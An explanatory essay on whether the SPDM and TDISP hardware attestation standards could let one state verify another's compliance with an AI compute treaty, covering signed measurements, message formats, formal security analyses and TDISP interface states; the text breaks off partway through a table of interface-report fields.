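# SPDM and TDISP: Can Existing Device Attestation Standards Verify an AI Treaty?

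## What a signed report from a chip can tell an inspector

Remote attestation is a computer security technique in which hardware signs a statement about its own identity and state, so that someone elsewhere can check it before relying on the hardware. Two industry standards carry such statements inside modern servers. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a device such as a graphics processor uses to prove its identity and report its firmware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is part of PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer's main processor and its add-in cards. It defines how a device joins a virtual machine that runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, within a stated threat model. Both standards came out of commercial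 computing, where the usual worry is a customer's data on someone else's machine. More recently, AI governance researchers have begun to ask whether such security features could let one country check that another is keeping an agreement on AI.

If two states agree to limit AI computing, an inspector from one might receive a signed message from a chip in a data centre in the other. How much can she conclude from it, and could the existing SPDM and TDISP standards provide the rest of the information she needs?

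### From a secret key to a checked report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can feasibly produce one. During manufacture, the maker of an attesting chip fixes a different secret in the hardware of each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The secret may be the private key itself or a value from which the chip derives its keys. The secret and the small part of the chip that uses it form the root of trust, which every later check depends on.

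The inspector has never seen this chip's public key and needs evidence that it belongs to a genuine chip. The maker provides a certificate, a short signed document that ties the public key to a chip it produced. A higher certificate authenticates the key that signed the lower one, and the chain of certificates ends at an authority that the verifier (the party checking the report) already trusts. For commercial chips, that authority is normally the chip maker.

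To report its state, the chip takes measurements as it starts. A measurement is usually a hash, a short string computed from a piece of firmware or a group of settings, which changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of attestation systems, gives an example with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel before starting that. No layer can rewrite the measurement taken of it, so altered code cannot hide the change. Nothing measures the read-only code, so somebody, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

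To interpret a hash, the verifier compares it with a reference value, usually one that the chip maker has published. A match shows that the chip loaded exactly the firmware that the value represents, but not whether that firmware is good. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems "in a good state (for some value of 'good')", and the parties to a treaty would have to agree on what counts as good.

One more step stops the operator from recording an honest reply in January and playing it back in June. The verifier picks a fresh random number *n* and sends it to the chip. The chip signs that number together with its measurements *m*, using its private key *sk*:

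σ = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*)

The verifier accepts the report if the certificate chain leads to a trusted root, the signature σ is valid under the chip's public key, the measurements *m* equal the reference values, and *n* is the number she just sent. She then knows that a holder of the private key *sk* signed *m* after she sent *n*.

A signed report proves less than it may seem to. The signature is fresh, but the measurements, *m*, may date from start-up, so a chip that loaded approved firmware and was compromised later can return the same *m*. The signature also identifies the chip only if nobody has extracted its private key, *sk*. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, contrasts attestation with secure boot, in which a chip refuses to start firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite,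 while attestation needs a private key that stays secret for years in a building that belongs to the party under inspection.

### Five treaty claims

Three studies set out most of what the inspector would have to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve fast, and that a treaty may have to cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation RAND, covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes an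 opponent with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on cheating. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford study, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both 2025 papers, so agreement among the three studies counts for less than three independent findings would.

Together they call for five kinds of treaty claim, meaning statements about chips or their use that one state must be able to prove to another. The claims cover which chips exist, what firmware and settings they run, where they are, how many work together, and what they have computed.

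Harack and colleagues propose a registry of existing chips that lists each one's unique identifier and owner. A private key in the chip makes a good identifier, though they have doubts about how secure current keys are. They note that adhesive glitter and a photograph of it might be enough if inspectors update the registry by hand. Attestation can't reveal a chip in a hidden data center, because that chip sends no report and signed reports from declared chips contain no information about it. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to track new chips from the factory, which they think is feasible because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

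Attestation was invented to verify a device's firmware and settings. This claim matters mostly because the report's other claims depend on it. If the inspector knows what code controls the chip, and knows that this code reports accurately, she can begin to believe the rest. Settings matter as much as code, since an operator can leave approved firmware in place and switch off an optional protection.

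Attestation alone doesn't show where a chip is. Harack and colleagues observe that a verifier can complete it without knowing the machine's location. Finding the location takes an additional method, such as timing the chip's replies, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could already count chips on site, but that a sufficiently secure on-chip location method was at least two years away when they wrote. An army may also refuse to disclose its chips' precise locations.

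The number of chips working together matters because training a large model requires them to exchange data constantly. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry a model's text answers, but not enough data for pods to train a model together efficiently. Networking equipment, cameras and visits would enforce this without signed reports or access to anyone's code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests using the chips themselves, with encrypted links between them helping to show which ones belong to a cluster.

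What the chips computed is the hardest of the five to verify. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, in which a chip signs a statement that a given model came from given code and data. Developers have already built and released a limited version. But the record may be incomplete, because an operator can delete an incriminating certificate or never create it. The inspector therefore also needs an account of all computing time on every declared chip, and some assurance that no undeclared chips exist. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate subgoals and point out that a cheating state will exploit whichever is weakest.

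### How much the proposals ask of the chip

Harack and colleagues distinguish on-chip features that already exist from those that would need to be invented. They call the existing ones extremely useful, above all confidential computing, which means running work inside a TEE and attesting to it. One of their two main schemes depends on it. The inspected state runs its work in its own data centre, and the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short hashes that fix the code and data without revealing them. Later the state presents the real code and data in a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured. Software there confirms that they match the commitments, tests them against the treaty's rules and releases only the result. Nobody has yet built such a system. The researchers conclude that states could not verify rules for computing in data centres today but could after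 about five years of serious effort.

The same paper is much less favorable toward new on-chip mechanisms. Designing them and replacing enough old chips would take years. The other side also could not check them, because no known method can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip.

Baker and colleagues treat the chip as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Their on-chip layer requires a protected private key and secure boot that at least shows signs of tampering. Confidential computing helps but is optional. They think this layer gives the clearest view of what a chip does, but they doubt that the security features of the 2025 generation of chips or its successor would withstand attack. Scher and Thiergart also think existing chips, including Nvidia's H100, which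 has its own private key, are probably not secure against a capable state.

The Oxford paper sounds more hopeful than the others, but the difference is smaller than it looks because its scheme doesn't rely on the chip alone. The scheme presumes that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. It is still unclear whether cameras and inspections around a chip can make up for weaknesses inside it. They plausibly can if an operator physically tampers with the chip, but they do little against a flaw that the designer put there on purpose.

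### A scale for what is missing

Five steps are better for judging SPDM and TDISP than a division into existing and new features, because a good deal of work lies between the two.

| Step | What has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | The verifier uses reports that chips already produce | Comparing a chip's firmware hash with the maker's reference value |
| A profile | States and makers agree which existing fields are mandatory and what they mean | Every declared chip reports its debug setting in the same form |
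| New firmware | Makers write and sign new code for chips already in service | A signed running total from counters the chip already has |
| New silicon | Makers design and fabricate different chips | A key store that withstands a state laboratory |
| A new protocol | Standards bodies define new exchanges and makers adopt them | A form of proof that no existing message can carry |

A claim belongs at the highest step that any part of it requires. The steps are only roughly in order of cost. Makers might deliver a new protocol as a firmware update, sooner than they could deliver new silicon, but it comes last because rival companies in rival countries would all have to adopt it. New silicon is also slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly Nvidia's data-centre shipments for 2023, would cost $120 billion. Firmware, in the middle of the scale,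 offers some hope, since O'Gara and colleagues think that some governance mechanisms may need only changes to firmware or drivers on top of secure boot and TEEs.

Even if a treaty needs no new protocol, most of the work may remain, because a protocol only specifies how a request and its response are sent. For example, firmware could write "Rotterdam" into a field reserved for the manufacturer's data. An existing message format can carry the word, the chip would sign it, and the inspector's software would accept the signature, but none of this would show that the chip is in Rotterdam. For an inspector to rely on that field, someone would have to add a way to measure location, protect the key that signs the result, and get agreement on what the field means.

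Ruiloba Portilla's survey of 84 standards shows a similar pattern. Attestation is well covered, with 17 protocols, though the survey found none common to the TEEs of Intel, AMD and Arm. It also found no standard for tamper-evident logs of a server's activity, for sampling and rerunning past work, or for releasing a finding while keeping the underlying records private. The counts are rough because AI tools did much of the searching and rating. The survey's claim that no standard governs the channel between a processor's TEE and a graphics processor's memory is also hard to reconcile with TDISP, which exists largely to connect the two. The overall pattern is still believable. The treaty proposals focus mainly on features such as secure boot, so placing a claim about SPDM or TDISP on this scale means inferring from the specifications.

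### The customer and the inspector

Birkholz and colleagues list uses for attestation, including admitting laptops to a network, releasing health records to a machine and guarding a power grid against tampered controllers. For example, a hospital might rent a protected machine from a cloud company whose staff and other tenants it distrusts. It trusts the chip maker and accepts the maker's certificates and reference values as given. It cares about one machine for the length of one job.

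The inspector may have to distrust the chip's operator, the state that gives the operator orders, and the chip's maker. An American inspector has reason to doubt a certificate chain that ends at Huawei, and a Chinese inspector has reason to doubt one that ends at Nvidia. An inspector also needs to know about every chip in the country, including those their owners want to hide.

Confidential computing also keeps the inspector from seeing the inspected state's work, since it hides work from everyone outside the protected area. Without something like the Oxford scheme's commitments and neutral data centre, she learns only that the chip is genuine and in a protected mode, and perhaps the hash of software she has never read.

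The hospital also has a remedy that the inspector lacks, because it can keep its records and rent another machine if the check fails. The inspector has nothing to withhold, and a failed check may mean very little. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often need maintenance or fail outright, so a chip that stops responding is not reliable evidence of tampering, and someone has to inspect it in person.

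## SPDM: how a device proves its identity and reports its state

Signed reports from chips need an agreed format, or an inspector would need separate software for every maker's products. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) supplies much of that format. It defines messages for proving a device's identity, reporting its firmware and opening an encrypted channel. The messages can travel over many kinds of connection, and companion documents adapt them to each. DMTF leaves it to whoever requests the reports to decide whether a device has passed.

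### Versions and members

DMTF released SPDM 1.0 in December 2019. Version 1.1 (2020) added encrypted sessions, and version 1.2 (2021) added Chinese national algorithms and a standard report of a device's debug state. Most of the features a treaty could build on, such as structured manifests and tamper-evident logs, arrived with version 1.3 in 2023. Version 1.4, from May 2025, adds algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A newer requester can work with an older device only by using the older version's features, so a chip whose firmware supports only up to version 1.2 can't return a structured manifest until its maker updates it. DMTF's open-source reference implementation, *libspdm*, supports every version from 1.0 to 1.4.

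SPDM is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, published in February 2026 as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. DMTF announced a month later that it contains SPDM 1.3.1 and three companion specifications. Diplomats might well prefer to cite an ISO standard over an industry consortium's document, but they would be citing a text from July 2024. It lacks the post-quantum algorithms of version 1.4 and the corrections to version 1.3 that DMTF issued in September 2024 and December 2025.

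*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) lists Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo among DMTF's members, along with AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia. Of the 41 people DMTF credits for version 1.4, three work for Alibaba, three for Lenovo, three for Nvidia and none for Huawei. The standard would therefore not be wholly foreign to a Chinese negotiator, though a company can belong to DMTF without building SPDM into its AI chips.

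### From first contact to an encrypted channel

In SPDM, the requester sends requests and the responder answers them. Inside one server, the requester is usually the main processor or a management controller. An inspector in another country has no direct connection to the chip, so a machine in the operator's building would normally act as requester on her behalf, passing on her nonce (the fresh random number that prevents replays) and sending back the result. The operator could withhold a reply but could not alter one without invalidating the signature.

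The requester first sends GET_VERSION, and the device replies with the SPDM versions it supports. GET_CAPABILITIES then returns a set of flags, two of which matter to an inspector. One shows whether the device can sign its measurements or only report them unsigned. The other shows whether it can take fresh measurements on request. If it can't, someone has to reset the device to get fresh measurements, which would interrupt any training run the chip is part of.

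The requester sends NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS to list the cryptographic algorithms it supports, and the device picks one of each type for the rest of the connection. DMTF lets the device's maker decide how the device chooses. If the device supports none of the listed algorithms, it selects none and cannot sign a report.

Next, the requester gets the certificates that identify the device. A device can hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. GET_DIGESTS returns a hash of each chain, so a requester that already has the chain can skip the download. Otherwise, GET_CERTIFICATE fetches it. In DMTF's example, the chain runs from a root certificate through vendor and model certificates to one for the individual device. Some devices use what DMTF calls the alias model, in which the device or its firmware generates the last certificates in the chain. A slot can also hold a chain from an issuer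 other than the chip maker, which matters to a state that distrusts the maker.

Certificates are public, so a device must also prove that it holds the matching private key. The requester sends a CHALLENGE message with a 32-byte nonce, and the device uses that key to sign a hash of the messages exchanged so far. Because the signature covers the earlier messages, it fails if an attacker between the two has altered them to make both sides settle for an old protocol version or a weak algorithm. The device also adds its own nonce, which stops the requester from choosing the data that the device signs.

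GET_MEASUREMENTS asks for the device's state. DMTF recommends sending it only after a successful challenge, so that the requester has already authenticated the certificates.

KEY_EXCHANGE sets up a private channel, called a session. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) describes the usual form. Each side sends a public value computed from a fresh secret, and both sides use these values to work out a shared key that an eavesdropper can't compute. The device also signs the exchange and returns a short code that only a holder of the new key could have produced. The requester confirms with FINISH, and it can sign too if the device requires proof of its identity. Two devices that already share a secret, typically from the factory, can set up a session from that secret without certificates. TDISP's messages travel inside such a session.

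### What the device signs

For measurements, the device does not sign its reply on its own. It signs a log, L1, of the whole conversation that led to the reply:

L1 = VCA ‖ request₁ ‖ response₁ ‖ … ‖ requestₙ ‖ responseₙ

σ = SPDMsign(*sk*, L1, "measurements signing")

VCA stands for the version, capabilities and algorithms messages. The log includes the last response without its signature field. The requester builds the same log, L2, from the messages it saw and checks the signature against it. The log contains both parts of the basic signed report, in which a chip signs a nonce *n* together with measurements *m*. The last request contains the requester's 32-byte nonce, *n*, and the responses contain *m* and another 32-byte nonce from the device. Since L1 begins with the opening messages, a machine that relays a report to a distant inspector has to send the full log.

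SPDMsign hashes L1, puts a prefix that includes the phrase "measurements signing" before the hash, and signs the two together. A challenge response uses a different phrase, so nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of message as a signature on the other. DMTF added the prefix in version 1.2 to prevent this misuse.

Signing is slow for a small device, so SPDM lets a requester make several measurement requests without signatures and ask for one signature at the end. If any other type of message comes between two measurement requests, both sides empty the log and start again, and the final signature no longer covers the earlier replies. DMTF therefore recommends that a requester not use any measurement until it has checked the signature. Inspection software could avoid the problem by asking for everything in one signed request.

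Two smaller fields are useful for inspections. The request can carry eight bytes of the requester's own data, such as an inspector's case number, which the device copies into its signed reply. The reply also has a two-bit flag for whether the device detected any change in the measurements since the earlier replies in the same log.

### What a measurement can hold

A device returns its measurements in blocks. Each block starts with a one-byte index, a one-byte format code and a two-byte size. In DMTF's own format, the rest of the block contains a type code, a length and the value. The top bit of the type code shows whether the value is a hash or the raw data. DMTF defines eleven types.

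| Type | What it describes | What DMTF fixes about the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0 | Read-only code built into the chip | Hash or raw data; the maker decides what goes in |
| 0x1 | Firmware that can change | Same |
| 0x2 | Hardware configuration | Same |
| 0x3 | Firmware configuration, such as policy settings | Same |
| 0x4 | Freeform manifest | Nothing; the format is the maker's |
| 0x5 | Device mode and debug state | A complete layout, bit by bit |
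| 0x6 | Firmware version number | No format |
| 0x7 | Firmware security version number | Preferably an 8-byte whole number |
| 0x8 | Hash-extend value | The method of calculation |
| 0x9 | Information without security weight, such as boot progress | Raw data only |
| 0xA | Structured manifest | A header naming whoever defines the rest |

An inspector can tell roughly what a measurement describes from its type code, but the index usually doesn't identify it exactly. DMTF sets no requirement on the scope, type or format of what a device reports at indices 0x01 to 0xEF, which are 239 of the 254 available. Index 3 might hold the hash of a memory controller's firmware on one maker's chip and a set of power limits on another's, and both replies would be valid SPDM. The same program could parse both replies and check their signatures, but it would need a separate document from each maker for each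 model to determine whether the chips were running approved code.

A manifest can list what each index contains, but this helps only if the inspector can read it, and a freeform manifest uses whatever format the maker chose. This is the main reason a treaty that relied on SPDM would need a profile. Nearly all of the profile for the lower indices has yet to be written.

DMTF reserves the top of the range, 0xF0 to 0xFE, and has so far assigned 0xFD to a manifest and 0xFE to the device mode. The device mode is probably the part of SPDM that a treaty could use with the least extra work. It shows whether the chip is in its manufacturing, normal, recovery or another operating mode, and whether invasive or non-invasive debug access is active. Invasive debug access may let someone read or change the device's keys or security-critical firmware, and DMTF advises against trusting a device in that mode.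 Another bit records whether anyone has turned on invasive debugging since the chip left manufacturing. An operator may hold a chip for years between inspections, so that history matters more to an inspector than the current setting.

Each of these bits is paired with a second bit that shows whether the device can report the condition at all. A zero in the first bit can mean either that the condition is absent or that the device can't report it, so the software has to check both. Support for the device-mode block is optional. A profile could make it mandatory, but chips that lack it might then need new firmware, or new silicon if the hardware keeps no debug history.

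### Room for a treaty's own data

The structured manifest, type 0xA, is the most promising place for data that DMTF did not anticipate. It begins with a short header that identifies the organisation responsible for the contents, and that organisation defines everything after the header. The header can point to a dozen registries and standards bodies, including PCI-SIG, which runs PCI Express, and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security. Almost anyone can register a tag in one of these, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's registry for CBOR, a compact binary data format. A treaty organisation could register a tag and publish a definition of its manifest without any change to SPDM.

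Suppose the manifest takes 200 bytes, enough for two 48-byte hashes and about ten 8-byte numbers, with some room left for CBOR's labels. Assume the tag takes 3 bytes and the chip signs with ECDSA P-384, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. The inspector sends a 45-byte request that contains her nonce and specifies index 0xFD, raw data and a signature. The size of the reply adds up as follows.

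| Part of the reply | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Block index, format and size | 4 |
| Type code and length of the value | 3 |
| Registry number and length of the tag | 2 |
| CBOR tag | 3 |
| Treaty manifest | 200 |
| **Measurement record** | **212** |
| Start of the response message | 8 |
| Device's nonce | 32 |
| Length of the optional extra data (here zero) | 2 |
| Inspector's eight bytes, copied back | 8 |
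| ECDSA P-384 signature | 96 |
| **Whole response** | **358** |

These figures come from DMTF's field definitions, not from any treaty proposal. They suggest message size is no obstacle. If 100,000 chips each reported once an hour, the replies would total about 36 megabytes an hour.

Getting the 200 bytes is harder, because the scheme needs new firmware as well as a profile. The firmware has to gather the figures and put them in the manifest, and the chip's maker has to sign it. DMTF also requires a device that has a manifest to put it at index 0xFD, which seems to leave room for only one. A chip that already returns its maker's manifest there would have to combine the two, and the treaty organisation and the maker would have to agree on how. Adding the treaty's data as a nested item would be easy enough in CBOR, but agreeing on it with several competing makers might take longer.

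Hash-extend values, type 0x8, suit a record that grows over time. The value starts as a string of zeros. For each new item *d*, the device hashes the old value together with the item:

HEM₀ = 0, HEMᵢ = H(HEMᵢ₋₁ ‖ *d*ᵢ)

The items go into a separate log, which the requester can fetch with a dedicated message. An inspector recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the signed value. If the operator has removed, altered or reordered an entry, the two don't match. They can also differ for other reasons, and DMTF gives a procedure for those cases. A chip might, for instance, add the hash of every program it loads, and a single 48-byte value would then be enough to check a log of any length.

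That is close to what the treaty studies propose for records of computing work, but it has two gaps. The log contains only what the firmware is programmed to add. A reset also typically wipes a device's working memory, so unless the firmware saves the value somewhere permanent, an operator could restart the chip and begin a clean log. A profile would have to require a permanent reset counter, or something similar, that the operator can't turn back.

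Vendor-defined messages go further than either of these, since they let an outside body add new requests and replies. The sender names a registry and an organisation, as in the manifest header, and the rest of the message is free-form. TDISP uses this route. The drawback for a treaty is that SPDM's measurement signature covers only the opening messages and the measurement requests and replies. The encrypted session protects a vendor-defined reply, but both ends of the session hold its keys. The requester can trust that the reply is genuine, but it could have forged the same reply, so the record would not convince a third party. If the operator's machine is the requester, the inspector is that third party. Any treaty data sent this way would need its own signature inside the message.

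Version 1.3 also introduced events, which a device can use to notify a subscriber that a measurement has changed or that a pending update will change one. An inspector who kept a session open could learn of a firmware change without having to ask, but DMTF's design gives subscribers no power to stop an update. Devices do not have to support either notice.

### What the formal analyses found

SPDM had no significant published security analysis before 2023. That year Cremers and colleagues, at the CISPA research centre in Germany, built the first formal models of version 1.2.1. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a protocol has a given security property, or for a counterexample. The protocol was too large to analyse whole, so they split it into four models, one for attestation and one for each of the three ways to open a session: with certificates, with public keys exchanged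 beforehand, or with a shared secret. Tamarin proved the properties they checked in each model.

The 2024 follow-up paper combined the parts into one model with 71 rules. Its longest proof takes 261 steps, compared with 53 before. The attacker in the model controls the whole network and can obtain false certificates for honest devices, but can't break the cryptography. Tamarin found an attack, although Cremers and colleagues had expected the combination to be secure and merely hard to prove. By mixing steps from two of the ways to open a session, an attacker with no keys could make a device accept it as the partner with which the device shared a secret. The attack also worked on DMTF's reference code, and DMTF registered the flaw with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The researchers attribute the failure to interactions between the parts that separate models could not capture. Version 1.2 also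 didn't explicitly describe which steps may follow which, so they had to reconstruct the order from the text.

They proposed a repair and proved that the repaired protocol has the properties they wanted when all the session types run together. DMTF has since added the repair to both the standard and the reference code. Chips running older firmware may lack the repair, so a treaty's list of acceptable firmware would have to exclude some otherwise unremarkable versions.

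An inspector would have little reason to use the method that failed, because it needs a secret that both sides received in a trusted setting. She would rely on certificates and signed measurements instead. The proof of the repaired protocol is encouraging for these, but its "measurement integrity" means only that the data the requester received are the data the device sent. The model does not cover whether the device measured itself honestly. It also leaves out an operator who extracts the device's private key from the chip, the threat that most worried the treaty studies. The proof concerns version 1.2, and structured manifests, hash-extend values and events were all added later.

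### Which algorithms, and for how long

SPDM supports Chinese cryptographic standards as well as American ones. A device can sign with RSA, with several elliptic-curve schemes, or, since version 1.2, with SM2, the Chinese national signature standard. SPDM also supports the related SM3 hash and SM4 cipher, and the version ISO adopted includes all three. A Chinese chip could therefore sign its reports with SM2, and an American inspector's software could verify them, under the same international standard.

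However, the device picks one signature algorithm for each connection, and SPDM cannot put two signatures on one report. Hybrid schemes use two signatures so that a forger has to break both algorithms, which would appeal to two states that each suspect the other's cryptography. A chip with two kinds of key could still sign two reports, one per connection, and an inspector could insist on both, but a profile would have to require this explicitly.

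Version 1.4 adds post-quantum signatures, which rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. These signatures are much larger than the older kinds. The right-hand column shows how long the 358-byte reply from the example would become under each scheme.

| Signature scheme | Signature (bytes) | Whole reply (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| SM2 | 64 | 326 |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 358 |
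| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 3,571 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 4,889 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest | 7,856 | 8,118 |
| SLH-DSA, largest | 49,856 | 50,118 |

These sizes are trivial for a data centre's network, but they can exceed what a small device can send in one piece. SPDM has supported splitting long messages since version 1.2.

Researchers may find a weakness in any of these algorithms while a treaty is in force. A state that found one first could keep it secret and forge reports that the other party relies on. It would need only the public key in the chip's certificate, not access to the chip. An agreement meant to last ten years should probably not depend on a signature algorithm that the chips can't replace.

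How hard a replacement would be depends on the chip. If firmware derives the signing key from a built-in secret, the maker could issue an update that derives an ML-DSA key instead. SPDM already has messages for asking a device for a certificate request and for loading the new certificate chain into a slot. If the signing circuit handles only ECDSA, the change needs new silicon. In either case, the maker has to certify the new key while the old signature still proves that the request comes from a genuine chip. Once the old algorithm is broken, somebody would have to visit each chip and establish its identity by hand.

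A broken signature algorithm affects old reports differently. An inspector who checked a fresh signature last year can still trust that report if the algorithm is broken this year, because she saw the reply arrive before the break. But she can no longer use the report to prove a violation to others, since the accused state can call it a forgery. Both governments could guard against this by exchanging hashes of the reports as they come in, using a hash function that remains sound. A report that matches a hash exchanged before the break must have existed before anyone could forge it.

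## TDISP: how a device is joined to a protected virtual machine

SPDM identifies a chip and reports its firmware. It doesn't show which virtual machine the chip is working for or who can read the data that passes between them. TDISP deals with both. It builds on SPDM and on Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the PCI Express feature that encrypts traffic between a processor and a device. PCI-SIG published TDISP in July 2022 as an optional addition to PCI Express (Solomon 2023, *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*). It is now section 11 of the PCI Express 6.1 standard, as cited in *PCI/TSM*, a patch by Williams that adds TDISP support to the Linux kernel.

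### Why devices need a bounce buffer

A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory private from the hypervisor, the software the operator uses to divide one computer among several virtual machines. A graphics processor normally reads its data directly from main memory, and a compromised device could use the same access to copy a customer's secrets. The *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (Intel, 2023) explains that the basic version of TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, bars every device from private memory.

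The virtual machine then has to exchange data with the device through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary unprotected memory. To send a batch of training data to a graphics processor, it encrypts the data and copies them into the buffer, and the device fetches them from there. Results come back the same way. The copying and encryption slow the exchange. The device also has to decrypt what it receives. Older accelerators can't do this, so they can't compute on the data at all, and newer ones typically need their maker's own scheme for agreeing on a key.

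TDISP lets a virtual machine check a device and then give it access to private memory, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. Both the processor and the device must support TDISP. Intel has built support into its Xeon 6 processors and reported that Nvidia planned to support it on its Blackwell platform.

### The parts

The full PCI Express text is not public, but Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023), written for device designers, restates most of TDISP's rules. On the host computer, the TEE security manager (TSM) enforces the rules for the confidential virtual machines. Inside the device, the device security manager (DSM) handles the SPDM messages and keeps each virtual machine's data separate from everyone else's. The hypervisor, which is untrusted, attaches and detaches devices.

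A virtual machine receives a TEE device interface (TDI), which can be a whole device or one of several slices that the device presents as separate devices. One virtual machine may accept many interfaces, but an interface can belong to only one virtual machine at a time. Each virtual machine decides separately whether to trust a device. A virtual machine that accepts even one slice depends on the device's entire security manager, including how well that manager separates the slices.

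The protocol is designed to keep data confidential and to detect tampering and replayed traffic. It is not designed to prevent denial of service, so an operator can always cut a device off.

### From first contact to a running interface

The hypervisor starts the process, and the TSM acts as the SPDM requester. After the opening messages, the TSM downloads the certificate chain in the device's first slot and sets up an encrypted session. It then uses the session to collect the measurements and any chains in the other seven slots. The hypervisor carries every message to and from a mailbox on the device, but it cannot read or alter the session's contents. Intel's TSM later hands all the chains to the virtual machine, so a chain installed by a treaty body in a spare slot would reach the software that has to judge the device.

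Intel's 2023 design uses SPDM 1.2 even when the device supports a later version, so its session could not carry the structured manifests and hash-extend values of version 1.3. A chip might still supply them over a separate SPDM connection. The host also doesn't prove its identity to the device, although SPDM allows for that.

The TSM then delivers the IDE keys inside the SPDM session, using a small companion protocol called IDE_KM. Its KEY_PROG message loads a key, K_SET_GO puts the key into use and K_SET_STOP retires it. PCI Express sorts traffic into writes that need no reply, requests that do, and replies. IDE handles each type separately in each direction, so starting a stream takes six KEY_PROG messages. The TSM also loads the matching keys into the processor's port. From then on, the two ends encrypt the packets and attach a check value that exposes alterations. Switches along the way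 can forward the packets but can't decrypt them. Each packet also has a protected marker, the T bit, which shows that it came from inside a trusted execution environment.

The SPDM session and the IDE stream cover the whole device, while the remaining steps apply to one interface. The hypervisor configures the interface and has the TSM send LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST. After that, the device must treat any change that affects the interface's security as an error.

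The lock request has an option, NO_FW_UPDATE, that blocks firmware updates while the lock lasts. Some devices can replace their firmware without a restart, and Intel wants them to keep the session and the encrypted link alive when they do. Without the option, a chip could finish a job on different firmware from the version it reported at the start. The virtual machine can collect fresh measurements, but only if its software is written to do so. Intel's TSM doesn't check whether updates are blocked and leaves that decision to the virtual machine. A treaty profile would probably have to require the option.

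The virtual machine now gets the device's certificates and measurements from the TSM and checks them against its own policy. If the device passes, the virtual machine fetches the interface report, checks it, and accepts the memory ranges it will share with the device. It then has the TSM send START_INTERFACE_REQUEST, after which work can begin.

Intel divides these messages between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The hypervisor can have an interface locked or stopped, the virtual machine can fetch the report and start the interface, and either can query the interface's state. The operator's software therefore can't start an interface that the virtual machine has not approved.

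### The four states

An interface is always in one of four states, which determine the traffic it may handle.

| State | What it means | Access to the device's protected memory | Device's access to the virtual machine's private memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The starting state, with no protection; an ordinary virtual machine can use the interface | No protected memory exists yet | None |
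| CONFIG_LOCKED | The configuration is fixed and the virtual machine is checking it | Refused | None |
| RUN | The virtual machine has accepted and started the interface | Allowed over the encrypted link | Allowed over the encrypted link |
| ERROR | The device has detected a threat to the interface's security | Refused | None |

For protected device memory, the rule comes down to a single test:

accept = (state is RUN) and (T = 1) and (the packet is on the interface's own IDE stream) and (the address is in that stream's range)

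If any part is false, the device rejects the packet. Memory that the device declares unprotected stays reachable in every state, so the virtual machine has to keep secrets out of it.

Events that move a locked or running interface to ERROR include the end of the SPDM session, a failed integrity check on the encrypted link, a reset of that part of the device, corrupted data that the device can't recover, and a configuration change that affects security. Device makers can add their own triggers. A debugging change that could expose data should shut down the encrypted link, which sends the interface to ERROR. To recover the interface, the TSM sends STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST, and the device erases the virtual machine's data and returns the interface to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The device may also return it to CONFIG_UNLOCKED without a request, as long as it erases the data first.

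The device sends no alarm when this happens. Intel explains that an attacker on the path could block or delay an alarm, so the device is only required to stop working. The virtual machine usually detects the problem when it reads one of the device's registers and gets all ones, and it can then request the interface's state.

An inspector would learn even less, because none of the messages in Intel's guide returns a history of past states. If a chip left RUN on Tuesday and an ordinary virtual machine used it until Thursday, an inspector using TDISP on Friday could not tell. A full reset also returns the device's measurement registers to their default values. Recording these gaps would require new firmware that logs them, or a reset counter like the one a profile would need for hash-extend values.

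### What the interface report contains

Intel's guide lists the report's fields in a table of what its TSM checks before passing the report on.

| Field | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Firmware update bit | Whether updates are blocked while the interface is locked or running |
| Two PASID bits | Whether the device labels its memory requests with a process number |
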